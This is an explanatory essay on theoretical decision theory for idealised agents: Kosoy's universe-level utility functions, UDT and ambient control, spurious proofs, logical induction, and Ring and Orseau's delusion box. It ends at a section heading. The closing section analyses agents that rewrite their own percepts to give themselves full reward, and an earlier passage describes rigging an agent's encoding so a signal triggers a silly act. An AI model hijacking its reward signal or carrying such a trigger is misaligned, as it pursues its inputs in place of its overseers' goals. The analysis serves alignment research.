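Vanessa Kosoy (2015), in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, defined utility on complete universes instead of single strings. A universe, in her treatment, is an infinite sequence x of 0s and 1s. The Solomonoff prior gives a measure μ on the set X of these sequences, and the agent's expected utility is

$$E_\mu(U)=\int_X U(x)\,d\mu(x)$$

She requires U to be bounded, meaning it stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Otherwise the expected utility usually doesn't exist. If utility is computable and has no maximum, then for every n a program can search for a universe worth more than n² and run it. Such a program needs only about log₂ n bits to specify n, so its weight is roughly 1/n. It therefore contributes about n to the expected utility, and these contributions grow without limit as n increases.

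Her example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, a live cell survives if two or three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. An agent inside this world wants gliders in the region it can influence, and it assigns a glider at step t a value of βᵗ, with β between 0 and 1.

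Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the region contains (2t + 1)² cells at step t. With β = 1/2, the discounted number of cells, summed over all steps, is 34. The discounted number of gliders must be lower, so the utility function is bounded.

Kosoy then wanted to "release" the agent, so that it would not assume that its world was the Game of Life but would look for instances of the game in any universe. She picks an encoding f that pairs every possible history of the region with one binary sequence. These histories include ones that break the rules of the game. One can write her utility function as

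$$U(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\,[\,g_t(h)-\alpha\,v_t(h)\,],\qquad h=f^{-1}(x)$$

Here h is the history that x encodes, gₜ is the number of gliders at step t among cells that follow the rules, vₜ is the number of cells that break the rules, and α is a positive constant. The penalty keeps the agent from being satisfied with a universe that merely displays pictures of gliders. In random noise, for example, each cell has an even chance of agreeing with the rules at the next step. The region has 121 cells at step 5, so about 60 would be penalized, and gliders that appeared by chance could hardly offset that.

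A commenter asked how this function could recognise a Game of Life running on an ordinary computer. Kosoy answered that one program can describe our physical universe and another, fairly short one can extract the cells from that description. Together they make one program that outputs a Game of Life history, and the Solomonoff prior gives that program some weight. Programs that run the game directly are much shorter and have far more weight, but they add the same amount to every option unless their runs depend on what the agent does.

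### What the encoding can change

Kosoy argues that the choice of f hardly matters, although it seems arbitrary. One encoding could write live cells as 1 and another as 0. A third could make a cell alive when the number of 1s so far is odd, so that the bits 1, 1, 0, 1 mean alive, dead, dead, alive. Let K be the length of the shortest program that translates one encoding into another. Like a translator between universal machines, this program adds at most about K bits to any other program, so the weight of a history changes by a factor of at most about 2^K.

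One of her critics replied that 2^K is a large factor, more than 10³⁰ for K = 100. In prediction such a factor does limited harm, because it can cause only about K errors before the data correct it, but there are no data to correct a utility function. The critic also described how to misuse f. Suppose someone wants the agent to do something silly whenever it sees a certain signal. The signal is compatible with infinitely many histories, and in some of them the silly act is the best one. An encoding that gives short programs to those histories makes the agent choose the silly act.

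Kosoy conceded that f affects the agent's prior in this way, but said the effect is no stronger than that of the choice of universal machine. An encoding that produces the silly act is about as complex as a machine that does. This is a fair answer to someone who already accepts the Solomonoff prior. It also means that the perverse machines in Leike and Hutter's work on AIXI have counterparts here, and Kosoy's agent is not protected from them.

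Another criticism was that the shortest program for a universe will probably contain only its basic physics, while people care about things at a much higher level, such as other people. Even if the program had several levels, they might not be the ones humans use. Peter de Blanc had studied a related problem under the name "ontological crisis", in which an agent's utility function refers to states in one model of the world, and the agent then adopts a better model that lacks those states. Kosoy said she meant to solve the questions de Blanc had explored.

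Kosoy proposes to treat human values like the glider example, but to replace the Game of Life with the model of the world that people have from birth or early childhood, which is mostly about humans, their emotions and their interactions. The agent would then care about anything that a short program can decode into this model, including biological humans and emulations of their brains. The critic worried that a real simulation would never match such a model exactly, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit. Kosoy's rule allows for this, because one flipped cell breaks the rules once and incurs a penalty of at most α. The larger difficulty is that nobody has written down the model that humans start with, whereas the rules of the Game of Life fit in a sentence.

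### The button nobody presses

Kosoy also restricts how utility may behave over infinite time. Suppose an agent can press a button at any step, and its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. At each step it can reason that waiting won't lower its utility, because it can still press later. If it always reasons this way, it never presses the button and gets 0. This is called the procrastination paradox.

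In the history hₙ, the agent presses the button only at step n. As n grows, hₙ agrees for more and more steps with the history in which the agent never presses the button, so the sequence h₁, h₂, h₃, … converges to that history. Every hₙ has utility 1 but the limit has utility 0, so the utilities do not converge to the utility of the limit.

Kosoy's condition, upper semicontinuity, rules out this drop. Whenever a sequence of histories converges, the utility of the limit must be at least as high as any value that the utilities in the sequence keep coming close to. The button agent satisfies the condition if pressing at step n is worth βⁿ instead of 1. With β = 0.9, pressing at step 10 is worth only 0.35, so the agent loses utility by waiting. Kosoy claims that the condition resolves the paradox in an exact mathematical sense, but her post does not give the proof.

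The condition allows upward jumps. For example, a person could value T years of life at a number that approaches 1 as T grows, but value living forever at 2. The condition also allows every computable utility function, because computing a utility to any given accuracy takes only finitely many bits of the history.

The wish for the Goldbach program to print "found" violates the condition if the agent gives every run that prints it the value 1. Runs that print "found" later and later converge to a run that never prints it, where the utility drops from 1 to 0. The wish that the program never print "found" satisfies the condition. An agent could keep the original wish by giving a run that prints at step n the value βⁿ. Kosoy pointed out that such a utility function has a practical advantage, because the agent only has to determine whether something happens soon enough to matter, rather than whether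 it ever happens.

### Short discounts and hidden steps

An agent that values all programs can still care about the distant future when it applies a discount such as βᵗ. With β = 1/2, an event at step 1,000 of a program counts 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as the same event at the start. But another program runs the same universe, discards the first 1,000 steps and outputs the rest, so the event comes at the start of its output. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, this program has about one millionth of the original program's weight, which is far more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

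Adding up the programs that discard s steps, for every s up to T, gives the discount that the agent effectively applies to step T:

$$d(T)\approx\sum_{s=0}^{T}2^{-K(s)}\,\beta^{\,T-s}$$

K(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number s. A number can have a description much shorter than itself, so this discount falls very slowly. Kosoy concludes that an agent whose utility function gives little or no importance to the distant future would still care a lot about it.

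The discount is also uneven, which Dai questioned in the comments. A typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to write down, but 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description. If that description takes 32 bits, the agent gives step 10¹⁰⁰ about 2³⁰⁰ times as much weight as a typical step of similar size. Kosoy had argued that without a penalty for distant places, the agent's utility would be dominated by Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance fluctuations in a universe that lasts long enough. Dai agreed that distant places need some penalty but saw no reason for this one. In reply, Kosoy suggested imagining a universal machine that runs on random input. The stretches of a universe that are easy to locate would then often appear at the beginning of an output, so there would be more copies of them.

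Dai then asked why only the output should count. A program that outputs a universe from step 10¹⁰⁰ onwards still computes all the earlier steps. If those steps count as well, the easily located stretch is only a small part of what the program does, and the agent cares much less about it.

The original form of UDT counts hidden steps because its utility function takes the whole execution history as input, while Kosoy's takes only the output. This difference matters for the program D, which can run every universe without outputting anything. D makes up the whole world for an agent that values histories, but if it outputs nothing, it has no value to an agent that values only outputs.

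### Worlds that no program computes

All these weights apply only to computable universes. Dai wanted to give uncomputable universes some weight too, for instance by giving the machine in the Solomonoff prior an oracle, a component that answers questions no program can answer. Kosoy thought this unnecessary, because the agent is computable and can't directly evaluate uncomputable hypotheses.

Kosoy and Dai argued about an alien artefact that appears to solve the halting problem. It takes a program and reports whether the program stops. Kosoy suggested testing it against proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the artefact never contradicts a proof, she argued, the simplest hypothesis is that it reports what ZFC can prove. Dai asked what we should conclude if it also gave prompt and reasonable answers where ZFC proves nothing. Kosoy said that it might use a stronger theory than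 ZFC. Dai replied that any formal theory leaves some programs undecided, while this artefact always answers. With enough tests, he argued, we could rule out every simple theory, and it should then seem more likely that the artefact is a true oracle, unless we had given that hypothesis probability zero from the start.

Kosoy gave up her first answer to this and offered a theorem that every testable infinite sequence is computable. A sequence x is testable if some program reads any sequence bit by bit and outputs probabilities that converge to 1 if the sequence is x and to 0 otherwise. From some point N on, the program always gives x a probability of at least one half, while every other sequence falls below one half at some point after N. Another program can therefore go through all strings of a given length and discard each one once all its continuations have fallen below one half, until only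 the beginning of x is left.

The theorem shows that no computable test can single out an uncomputable sequence in this way. An agent could still have reason to bet on the artefact, but an agent that gives it probability zero never will. Dai also argued that people who build an agent should need much stronger arguments before giving it an assumption it can't abandon through reasoning. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) still lists the problem as open. He cites Dai's older case of trustworthy aliens who say they have a halting oracle, and asks why we should be certain they are wrong.

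### Probabilities or degrees of caring

The weights also depend on the universal machine. Matolcsi observes that on some convoluted machine, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room can be written as a very short program.

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, compares four views of what such weights mean.

| What is real | What a world's weight expresses | Dai's difficulty with this view |
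|---|---|---|
| One world | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless |
| All worlds | Belief about which world one is in | Before any observation nothing favours one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All worlds, to different degrees | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All worlds | How much the agent cares about the world | It seems arbitrary which worlds the agent cares about more |

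Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem in every row. Weights that someone has before observing anything should express total ignorance, but weights from a universal machine contain information about which machine was used. Dai doesn't think the useful information evolution has given us solves this, because if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it too must have started from some prior, and the same question arises about that one. He leans towards treating the weights as degrees of caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. In the comments on her own post, Kosoy similarly argues that replacing the machine amounts to replacing the utility function, because only the product of weight and utility affects choices.

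A commenter on Dai's post objected that this view permits wishful thinking, because if no fact determines which worlds count, people could care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people don't choose what they care about in this way, just as they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether the commenter would put his money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai said, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point but said that wishing had failed whenever he had tried it, which suggested to him that he lives in a particular simple world, whatever he cares about.

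Benya gives a reason to doubt that such experience is decisive. If every possible experience occurs somewhere, a world that has looked simple so far may be one of the many complex worlds that will soon stop looking simple. Someone who cares mainly about what happens in simple worlds should still act as if this world were simple, because that is the case where their actions matter most to them.

Garrabrant defended the caring view in the same discussion. He believes there is no objective measure on the worlds. He weights them by simplicity because, with infinitely many worlds, this seems to him the closest one can get to caring about all of them equally. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that one could defend any theory this way. Someone who believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could say that infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that he cares more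 about those copies. Kokotajlo also imagined two groups of physicists who use different simplicity weights and therefore expect different results from a new particle collider. On Garrabrant's view, they disagree only about values. After the experiment, the group whose prediction failed could say that it turned out to live in a more complicated world, and it would have no reason to change its weights.

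Garrabrant accepted that he could find no objective difference between his own case and the teapot believer's. He compared it to the wrongness of killing, which from his point of view does not depend on his thinking it wrong. He added that if someone proved an objective measure existed, he would adopt it in place of his own. Kokotajlo took this kind of willingness to switch as evidence that people who hold the view don't really value simplicity and only wish they did.

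Dai, commenting on Benya's post, thought that the Solomonoff prior might be a distraction from the question of what we should care about. The prior was originally justified by the fact that its predictions converge to the right ones after enough observations. The corresponding argument for caring is much weaker: a person's brain holds finitely many bits of information, so the way they distribute their concern can't be too different from some universal prior. If a program of K bits computes the weight w(x) that a person gives to each world x, then w(x) is at most about 2^K times the Solomonoff weight of x. This limits how much the person can care about a world, but it doesn't imply that they should care that much. The limit is also very loose. If someone's values take a million bits to describe, they can give a world up to 2^1,000,000 times its Solomonoff weight, and later observations don't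 narrow the gap.

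## How a choice can affect a program that does not contain the agent

An agent can give a program a large weight and still be unable to affect it. The agent's choice affects a program only if the two are logically dependent, meaning that assuming a different output for the agent changes what one can infer about the program's run. This dependence can be complete, partial or absent, and it can exist even if the program never calls the agent.

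Suppose the agent is a program, agent(), that outputs either 1 or 2. The table lists four other programs that each print 1 or 2. The agent has not computed the digits of π mentioned in the table.

| What the program prints | Chance of a 1 if agent() outputs 1 | Chance of a 1 if agent() outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output of agent(), which it calls | 1 | 0 |
| The output of agent2(), a different subroutine that provably returns the same number | 1 | 0 |
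| The output of agent(), or the other number if a certain digit of π is 0 or 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 if a certain digit of π is even, otherwise 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent's choice affects the program that calls agent2() as much as the program that calls agent(), even if the first program contains none of the agent's code.

Partial dependence can also change which choice is best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent matches the agent with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when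 p is above 0.75.

With additive preferences, an independent program drops out of the choice however much the agent cares about it. The difference between two outputs a and b is

$$EU(a)-EU(b)=\sum_i w_i\,\big[E(u_i\mid a)-E(u_i\mid b)\big]$$

where E(uᵢ | a) is the expected utility of program i's run if the agent outputs a. For an independent program the bracket is zero, and multiplying zero by a large weight still gives zero. Suppose the agent gets utility 1 when a program prints 1, and it gives the program in the last row a billion times the weight of the one that calls agent(). The independent program adds 500 million to the score of both outputs. Output 1 scores 500,000,001 and output 2 scores 500,000,000, so the agent outputs 1, as it would if it didn't care about the independent program at all.

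### Newcomb's problem as a program without inputs

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only box 2, and is empty if it expected the agent to take both. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) starts from Slepnev's version of the problem, a program called world(). The program calls agent() once to decide what goes into box 2 and again to determine the payout. It returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 (take only box 2) and 1,000 if agent() returns 2 (take both).

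Nesov calls world() a constant program because it takes no input and its code alone determines its result. One can replace the two calls to agent(), which might otherwise seem like inputs, with the agent's own code. The program then has no part that could be called a control variable.

His second version, world2(), uses a different subroutine for the prediction:

```
world2():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent2() == 2:  box2 = 0
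    otherwise:         box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2:   return box1 + box2
    otherwise:         return box2
```

Here agent2() always returns the same number as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. The code gives a result for each combination of the two numbers:

| | agent() returns 1 | agent() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agent2() returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent2() returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

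An agent that looks only for calls to agent() treats the prediction as fixed. It finds that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more whatever the prediction is, so it takes both and gets 1,000. Causal decision theory gives the same choice, because the act doesn't cause the prediction. But agent() and agent2() return the same number, so the results 1,001,000 and 0 can't occur, and the agent gets 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both.

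The third version, world3(action), makes the mistake even more tempting because it receives the agent's action as an explicit input but still calls agent2() for the prediction. Nesov suggests putting agent() back in place of the input, which gives a constant program equivalent to world2(), and then working out every dependence from the code. On this view, the agent has to work out for itself what depends on its choice, and the decision problem should not specify it.

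### Choosing by proof

The agent in world2() can find the dependence by proving that if agent() = 1, then world2() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000. Nesov calls such a statement a "moral argument" because proving it justifies an action, in this case returning 1.

In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since agent() returns only one number, one of the two implications is true merely because its first half is false, and the agent can't tell beforehand which one. When it returns 1, the first half of the first implication is true, so the result of world2() is 1,000,000. The implication about returning 2 is also true, but only because the agent didn't return 2.

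Slepnev had already written an algorithm of this kind that an ordinary computer could run. It searches through all proofs up to a fixed length and returns the output with the highest proved result. The agent does not need to be told where it is in the world, because the proofs establish which parts of the world depend on its output. Nesov calls this ambient control, since the agent acts "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere".

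### From programs to any definition of utility

Nesov later dropped the requirement that what the agent controls be a program. He takes a theory such as ZFC and adds two symbols, A for the agent's actual action and U for the actual utility. The agent's code defines A, and any set of axioms may define U. Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. U can even be a number that no program computes, such as the probability of a paperclip string in the Solomonoff prior, which Slepnev's agent tries to raise.

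The definitions of A and U need not refer to each other. The agent connects them by finding a function F for which it can prove that F(A) = U and can also prove the value of F(X) for every possible action X. It then takes the action with the highest value. Any two such functions, F and G, must give the same value for every possible action X. If they didn't, A = X would imply two different values of U, and the agent could prove that it does not do X.

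In principle, an agent could use this kind of control on anything that has a definition. But Nesov notes that some definitions are constant with respect to a given agent, because all of its possible actions lead to the same outcome. A utility that depended only on an independent program would be constant in this sense.

In a comment on Slepnev's post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), Abram Demski proposed applying the proof method to all programs at once. His agent takes a prior over all programs as its world. Unlike AIXI's environments, which receive actions through a special channel, these programs need no marked place for the agent. The agent searches for a limited time for proofs that a given action leads to at least a certain expected utility, then takes the action with the highest proven bound.

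Demski said that the proposal still needs a way to assign utilities to programs, and that there is no obvious way to do this. Its use of lower bounds can also lead to poor choices. In an example with made-up numbers, every program has a utility between 0 and 1, so a program about which the agent can prove nothing counts as 0. Under action 1, the programs that the agent has settled contribute 0.30 and the true total is 0.35. Under action 2, the settled programs contribute only 0.20, but the true total is 0.60 because most of the value lies in programs whose runs are hard to analyse. The agent takes action 1 because it compares only the lower bounds. An agent that could make sensible guesses about the unsettled programs would do better, but that requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows.

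### Whether a fixed result can be controlled

The case for saying that agent() controls world2() has these steps:

1. The code of agent() fixes its output, and the code of world2() fixes its result.
2. While agent() is still reasoning, it knows neither number.
3. It can prove what the result is if it returns 1 and what the result is if it returns 2.
4. It returns the number with the better result.
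5. The implication for that number has a true first half, so world2() has the result that the agent proved.
6. Therefore agent() controls the result of world2().

Nesov argues that the agent can control the result of world2() even though that result is fixed, because the result takes into account the decision the agent will in fact reach. The agent normally can't know this decision before making it. The code of world2() fixes the result partly by fixing what agent() returns, and the agent's reasoning produces that number.

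The objection that a fixed outcome can't be controlled also applies to a deterministic physical world. There, the past fixes whether someone presses a button and whether a lamp then lights up, so by the same reasoning the person doesn't control the lamp. Someone can accept this and deny that anyone controls anything in a deterministic world, but then constant programs are not a special case.

Another difficulty is that the proofs work in both directions. One can infer from world2() returning 1,000,000 that agent() returns 1, although nobody would say that the payout controls the agent. The argument needs the fourth step to break this symmetry. agent() selects its output by comparing the implications, whereas world2() doesn't select anything.

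The steps about what the agent knows and what it can prove face more serious trouble.

### Spurious proofs

A false assumption implies every statement, so an agent that proves it won't return 2 can also prove that returning 2 would yield a billion, or that it would yield nothing. Such an implication is spurious, since it holds only because the agent doesn't take the action, regardless of what the action would achieve.

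Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how a spurious proof can make an agent turn down a larger reward. One action yields a reward of 5 and the other yields 10. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and for each action it uses the first reward it proves the action would yield. The problem arises if the agent knows that, for the action worth 10, it would find any proof that the reward is 0 before the correct proof.

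1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, and hence that taking the 10 would yield 0.
3. The agent finds this proof first, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves the statement "if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5".
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever PA proves a statement of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ", it also proves φ. So PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does take it.

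Nesov's remedy is a rule that tells the agent to act against any proof about what it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into an agent with an oracle that can determine whether a formal system S proves a given statement. The agent works as follows:

- If S proves that the agent does not take some action, it takes that action immediately.
- Otherwise, for each action it finds a utility that S proves to follow from the action. If there is none for some action, the algorithm breaks down.
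- It takes the action with the highest utility.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves the two correct implications from the code of world() alone. Suppose S also proved that returning 1 yields 42. Returning 1 would then have two different results, so S would prove that the agent doesn't return 1. The rule would then make the agent return 1 immediately, and S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S proves only true statements, so the agent finds only the correct implications and returns 1.

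Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". As long as S is sound, no proof triggers this step, so the agent never has to carry out the threat. The agent's choice is still fully determined, and an observer who reasons in a stronger system can prove what it will be, although S cannot.

The rule resembles a claim about human deliberation that a handout published by the Aristotelian Society (2026) presents for discussion. Philosophers who make this claim say that someone making a decision must not, from the same point of view, regard that decision as certain. This would be a norm for people or a fact about what deciding involves. Slepnev's agent needs the rule for a practical reason, because its comparison of its options would become meaningless if it could prove which one it will take.

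Benson-Tilsen shows that for his class of agents, only one search strategy guarantees the best result. The agent must look first for a proof that each action yields the highest possible utility, which has the same effect as playing chicken. He does not find the remedy wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

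The agent in cousin_it's post on modal fixed points doesn't use an explicit rule. It collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, rather than only the first one for each action, and then picks the best. Benja Fallenstein pointed out that it can still find spurious implications, but only when they do no harm. If PA proves that an action leads to two different outcomes, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action, and therefore that the action leads to the best conceivable outcome. The agent then takes some action for which it has proved the best outcome, and because PA is sound, it gets that outcome.

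Even a valid proof from someone else can mislead an agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof it receives as input. If the proof correctly establishes that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works on the problem by itself. A malicious proof searcher can give this agent a valid but spurious proof. The agent's willingness to act on the proof helps make the proof valid, so checking every line does not protect the agent.

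The remedies also work only for an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High", "Med" and "Low" yield 3, 2 and 1. A proof search from the outside may conclude that "Med" would have been best for this program, because PA proves that the program never returns "Med" and therefore also proves that if it returns "Med", the payoff is 3. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for this program to have chosen "High".

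*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives another example that weakens the inference from proof to control. Its universe yields 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the universe yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent returns 1 only if PA proves that returning 1 yields 10.

Assume that the agent returns 1. Then PA proves that returning 1 yields 10. PA also proves that the agent finds this proof, so it proves that the agent returns 1 and gets 10, which happens only if PA is consistent. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is possible only if PA is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and the agent gets 0. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that if the agent returns 1, it gets 0.

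In fact, PA is consistent as far as anyone knows. The agent returns 2 and gets 5, while a simple program that always returned 1 would get 10 in its place. The post argues that getting 0 isn't a real consequence of returning 1. Playing chicken doesn't help here, because PA does not prove that the agent won't return 1. (A proof of that would amount to a proof that PA is consistent.)

Yet if we assume that the agent returns 1, we can infer that PA is inconsistent. By the definition of logical dependence, the consistency of PA therefore depends on what this agent returns, but the agent does not control whether PA is consistent. So ambient control requires more than logical dependence. The proof-based theories identify cases where acting on a provable implication gives the right result, but they have no general test for telling these cases from the others.

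### Disguised copies and limited proofs

The prediction in world2() might run the agent's code with every name changed, inside an emulator inside another emulator. A proof-based agent has no separate method for recognising such a copy and doesn't need one if it can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same number. Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with a theory that uses a graph of the world in which one node represents the agent's algorithm. Someone would first have to determine which physical processes run that algorithm, even where the code is obfuscated or in another programming language.

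No method can recognise every disguised copy, because a test for whether two arbitrary programs return the same number would solve the halting problem. In world2(), an agent that can't prove the equality can't prove an exact result for either output. Demski's agent would instead use the worst case for each output. It can prove that returning 1 yields at least 0 and that returning 2 yields at least 1,000, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

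Someone who can prove that the two subroutines agree will say that the agent's choice determined the prediction, even though the prediction looked independent to the agent. An agent's output may therefore affect many programs that the agent cannot take into account when it chooses.

Limits on proof length also cause problems. Slepnev objected that the limit in his own earlier algorithm was an arbitrary constant that can't be derived from the world program. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the correct proofs, but an agent that has no limit and stops at the first proof may act on a spurious one. His oracle removes the limit, but no program can replace the oracle. In the version with modal fixed points, a computer can work out the answer when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. However, the world must be written as a formula of provability logic, a logic for statements about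 what PA can prove, and few interesting worlds can be written that way.

Being able to prove more does not always help an agent. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an agent can work out what its predictor will do. The agent's formal system proves that taking one box yields nothing and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. One could defend taking both boxes on the grounds that the agent's system can't prove the predictor's system consistent. Even so, the post calls it worrying that the agent's system proves only the bad result for taking one box.

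Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which an agent also does worse because it can predict the other player. A person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9, so the agent's best reply is to write 1.

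### Probabilities for logical facts

A proof-based agent can't handle the opponent that matches it 80% of the time, because there is no proof of what the opponent will do. The agent needs probabilities for statements that it can neither prove nor refute in the time it has. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of such probabilities existed.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal theory and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slower process lists the theorems. The probabilities act as prices for bets. A bet on a sentence with probability 0.6 costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. The defining condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

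The probabilities therefore converge to limits that are consistent with the theory. The algorithm also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. For instance, it assigns each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about one tenth long before it can compute that digit, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better. UDT's mathematical intuition has to estimate how programs will run, and the algorithm provides much of what that requires. However, its guarantees concern the long run and don't establish how soon it will give a good answer to a particular question.

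Logical induction doesn't determine what would happen if an agent did something it won't do. The obvious method is to use a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{result}=u\mid \text{output}=a)=\frac{P(\text{result}=u\ \text{and}\ \text{output}=a)}{P(\text{output}=a)}$$

As the algorithm learns that the agent never returns a, the denominator of the conditional probability approaches zero. A trader who knows that the conditional probability is wrong can then earn almost nothing from the error, so the condition on traders does little to correct it. This is another form of the problem of spurious proofs. Playing chicken is also less effective here. Benson-Tilsen observes that in one probabilistic framework, the rule of taking any action that has probability zero may only give those actions an infinitely small probability.

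One could make the agent act at random now and then, so that no action has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a positive probability isn't enough. An agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, it expects to be damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. It may therefore rate the best action below the poor one. The conditional probability is correct, but it mostly reflects what would lead the agent to take the action rather than what the action would achieve.

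The "Evidential Blackmail" problem shows that a choice can be evidence about something it does not affect. An agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the request arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal, so the agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

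Comparing whole policies before the request arrives, as UDT1.1 does, gives the right answer. An agent that would pay loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.6 million. This works because the policy does not affect the chance of a scandal, and the agent has to know that it does not. Logical induction gives no general procedure for deciding which facts to hold fixed.

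Philosophers have met a similar difficulty outside the theory of programs. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that some puzzles about people who know the consequences of their choices in advance are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, not for causal decision theory. Subjunctive supposition is reasoning about what would be true if something else were true.

Wolfgang Schwarz raises this problem for functional decision theory, a relative of UDT developed by Yudkowsky and Soares. Under this theory, an agent evaluates an option it won't take by supposing that its algorithm returns something it can't return. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses this option. That could have been true, so supposing it doesn't contradict mathematics.

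His suggestion suits predictors that examine the agent, since they would have made a different prediction about a different kind of agent. It is harder to apply to agent2(), whose code and output stay the same whatever kind of agent is choosing. If the agent supposes only that it is of a different kind, its choice may no longer make any difference to agent2(). The supposition would then avoid the mathematical falsehood, but it would also remove the dependence that let the agent's choice affect a program that does not contain the agent's code.

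## AIXI-type agents that value the environment and not the reward

The proof-based agents can have almost any definition of utility, but AIXI's utility is the sum of the rewards in its percepts. AIXI therefore values two environments equally if they return the same percepts, whatever else happens in them. If AIXI can change its own percepts, it has no reason to prefer earning a reward to giving itself the same reward.

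### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modelled this problem with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment and the box. In each cycle, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs this program on the percept from the inner environment, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes every percept on unchanged.

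An agent that maximises rewards between 0 and 1 can have the box replace every reward with 1. The agent doesn't know from the start that the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to this after some exploring. Let r̄ be the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, even if this earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a full reward when there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

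$$P>P\,\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold rises from two thirds when r̄ is 0.5 to about 91% when r̄ is 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

A new utility function doesn't solve the problem if it still depends only on percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match a goal, so it has the box produce those observations. Their prediction-seeking agent gets utility for every correct prediction, so it has the box produce a predictable sequence. Both agents stop receiving information from the inner environment, whereas the reward agent replaces only its reward and still receives everything else.

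A fourth agent seeks knowledge, meaning it tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent won't keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from percepts that it programmed itself. Their argument covers an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. But this agent values only knowledge, so an agent that wants something else to happen in the world needs a different remedy.

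### Moving the utility inside the sum

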